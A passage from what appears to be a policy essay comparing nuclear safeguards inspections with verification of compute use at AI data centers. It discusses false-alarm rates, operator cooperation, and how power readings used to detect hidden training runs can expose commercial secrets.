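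Lyman also notes that the team that designed the safeguards for Rokkasho named full cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator as the most important factor in their success. He concludes that even an advanced system is likely to fail if the parties are adversaries. The IAEA had to share an on-site laboratory with the Rokkasho operator, which he thinks creates an opportunity for tampering. An inspector looking for a falsified data-center history can't assume cooperation, so they should give the most weight to the checks that require the least cooperation, such as the utility's records and the inspectorate's own calibrations.

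### False alarms and commercial secrets

Most alarms will be false if most operators are honest. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, an inspectorate that checks 200 sites, two of which are hiding runs, should expect about ten false alarms and at most two real ones. At a rate of 0.1 percent, about nine in ten alarms would be real, but only if the hidden runs were large enough for the stricter test to detect.

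The burden of a false alarm depends on how far the investigation goes. Rechecking a spreadsheet takes hours, and calibrating a site's sensors might take a few weeks. A ten-day pause at the reference facility would cost about $37 million at Baker and colleagues' price. Kuperman and colleagues warn that too many false alarms can lead operators to ignore alarms or switch the detectors off, and the level gauge at THORP is an example. Lyman nevertheless thinks inspectors should accept more false alarms. He argues that people put up with them in airport security after the attacks of 2001, and that the loss of material for a nuclear weapon would be far worse. For data centers, the same argument supports sensitive tests with cheap first steps, but it is a much weaker reason for frequent pauses.

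Investigations can also expose commercial secrets. A competitor who saw the reference facility's hourly power readings could see a 42 MW load start, drop when training failed and end after 90 days. They could roughly estimate the size of the run from that and the type of chip, and perhaps guess when a new model was due. More frequent readings would also show the timing of the training steps. At a site that rents out its computers, the readings would also reveal something about the customers.

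Nuclear operators have similar worries. The IAEA's handbook expects inspectors to protect industrial secrets, but that hasn't always satisfied them. Kuperman and colleagues report that in 2004, inspectors at Brazil's Resende enrichment plant found large parts of it behind walls and coverings, which Brazil said protected proprietary technology. The two sides agreed on access later that year. Iranian officials have made a more serious accusation, that saboteurs might have infiltrated the IAEA.

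Baker and colleagues would limit the information that leaves the site. In the strictest version, a compliance test reports only yes or no. Even a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm or a little of the training data, though a large model's parameters would take up far more space. For an energy balance, a computer that both sides had examined could keep the detailed readings at the site and report only whether the discrepancy exceeded the agreed limit.

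A yes-or-no answer on whether the records agree is enough to raise an alarm, but it gives an inspector little to investigate with. To distinguish a faulty flow meter from an overlooked power feeder, the inspector needs to see how the discrepancy changes with load and over time. Hourly readings would be enough for most of these checks. Recognizing the repeating pattern of training takes at least two readings a second, which would show a competitor much more about how the developer works.
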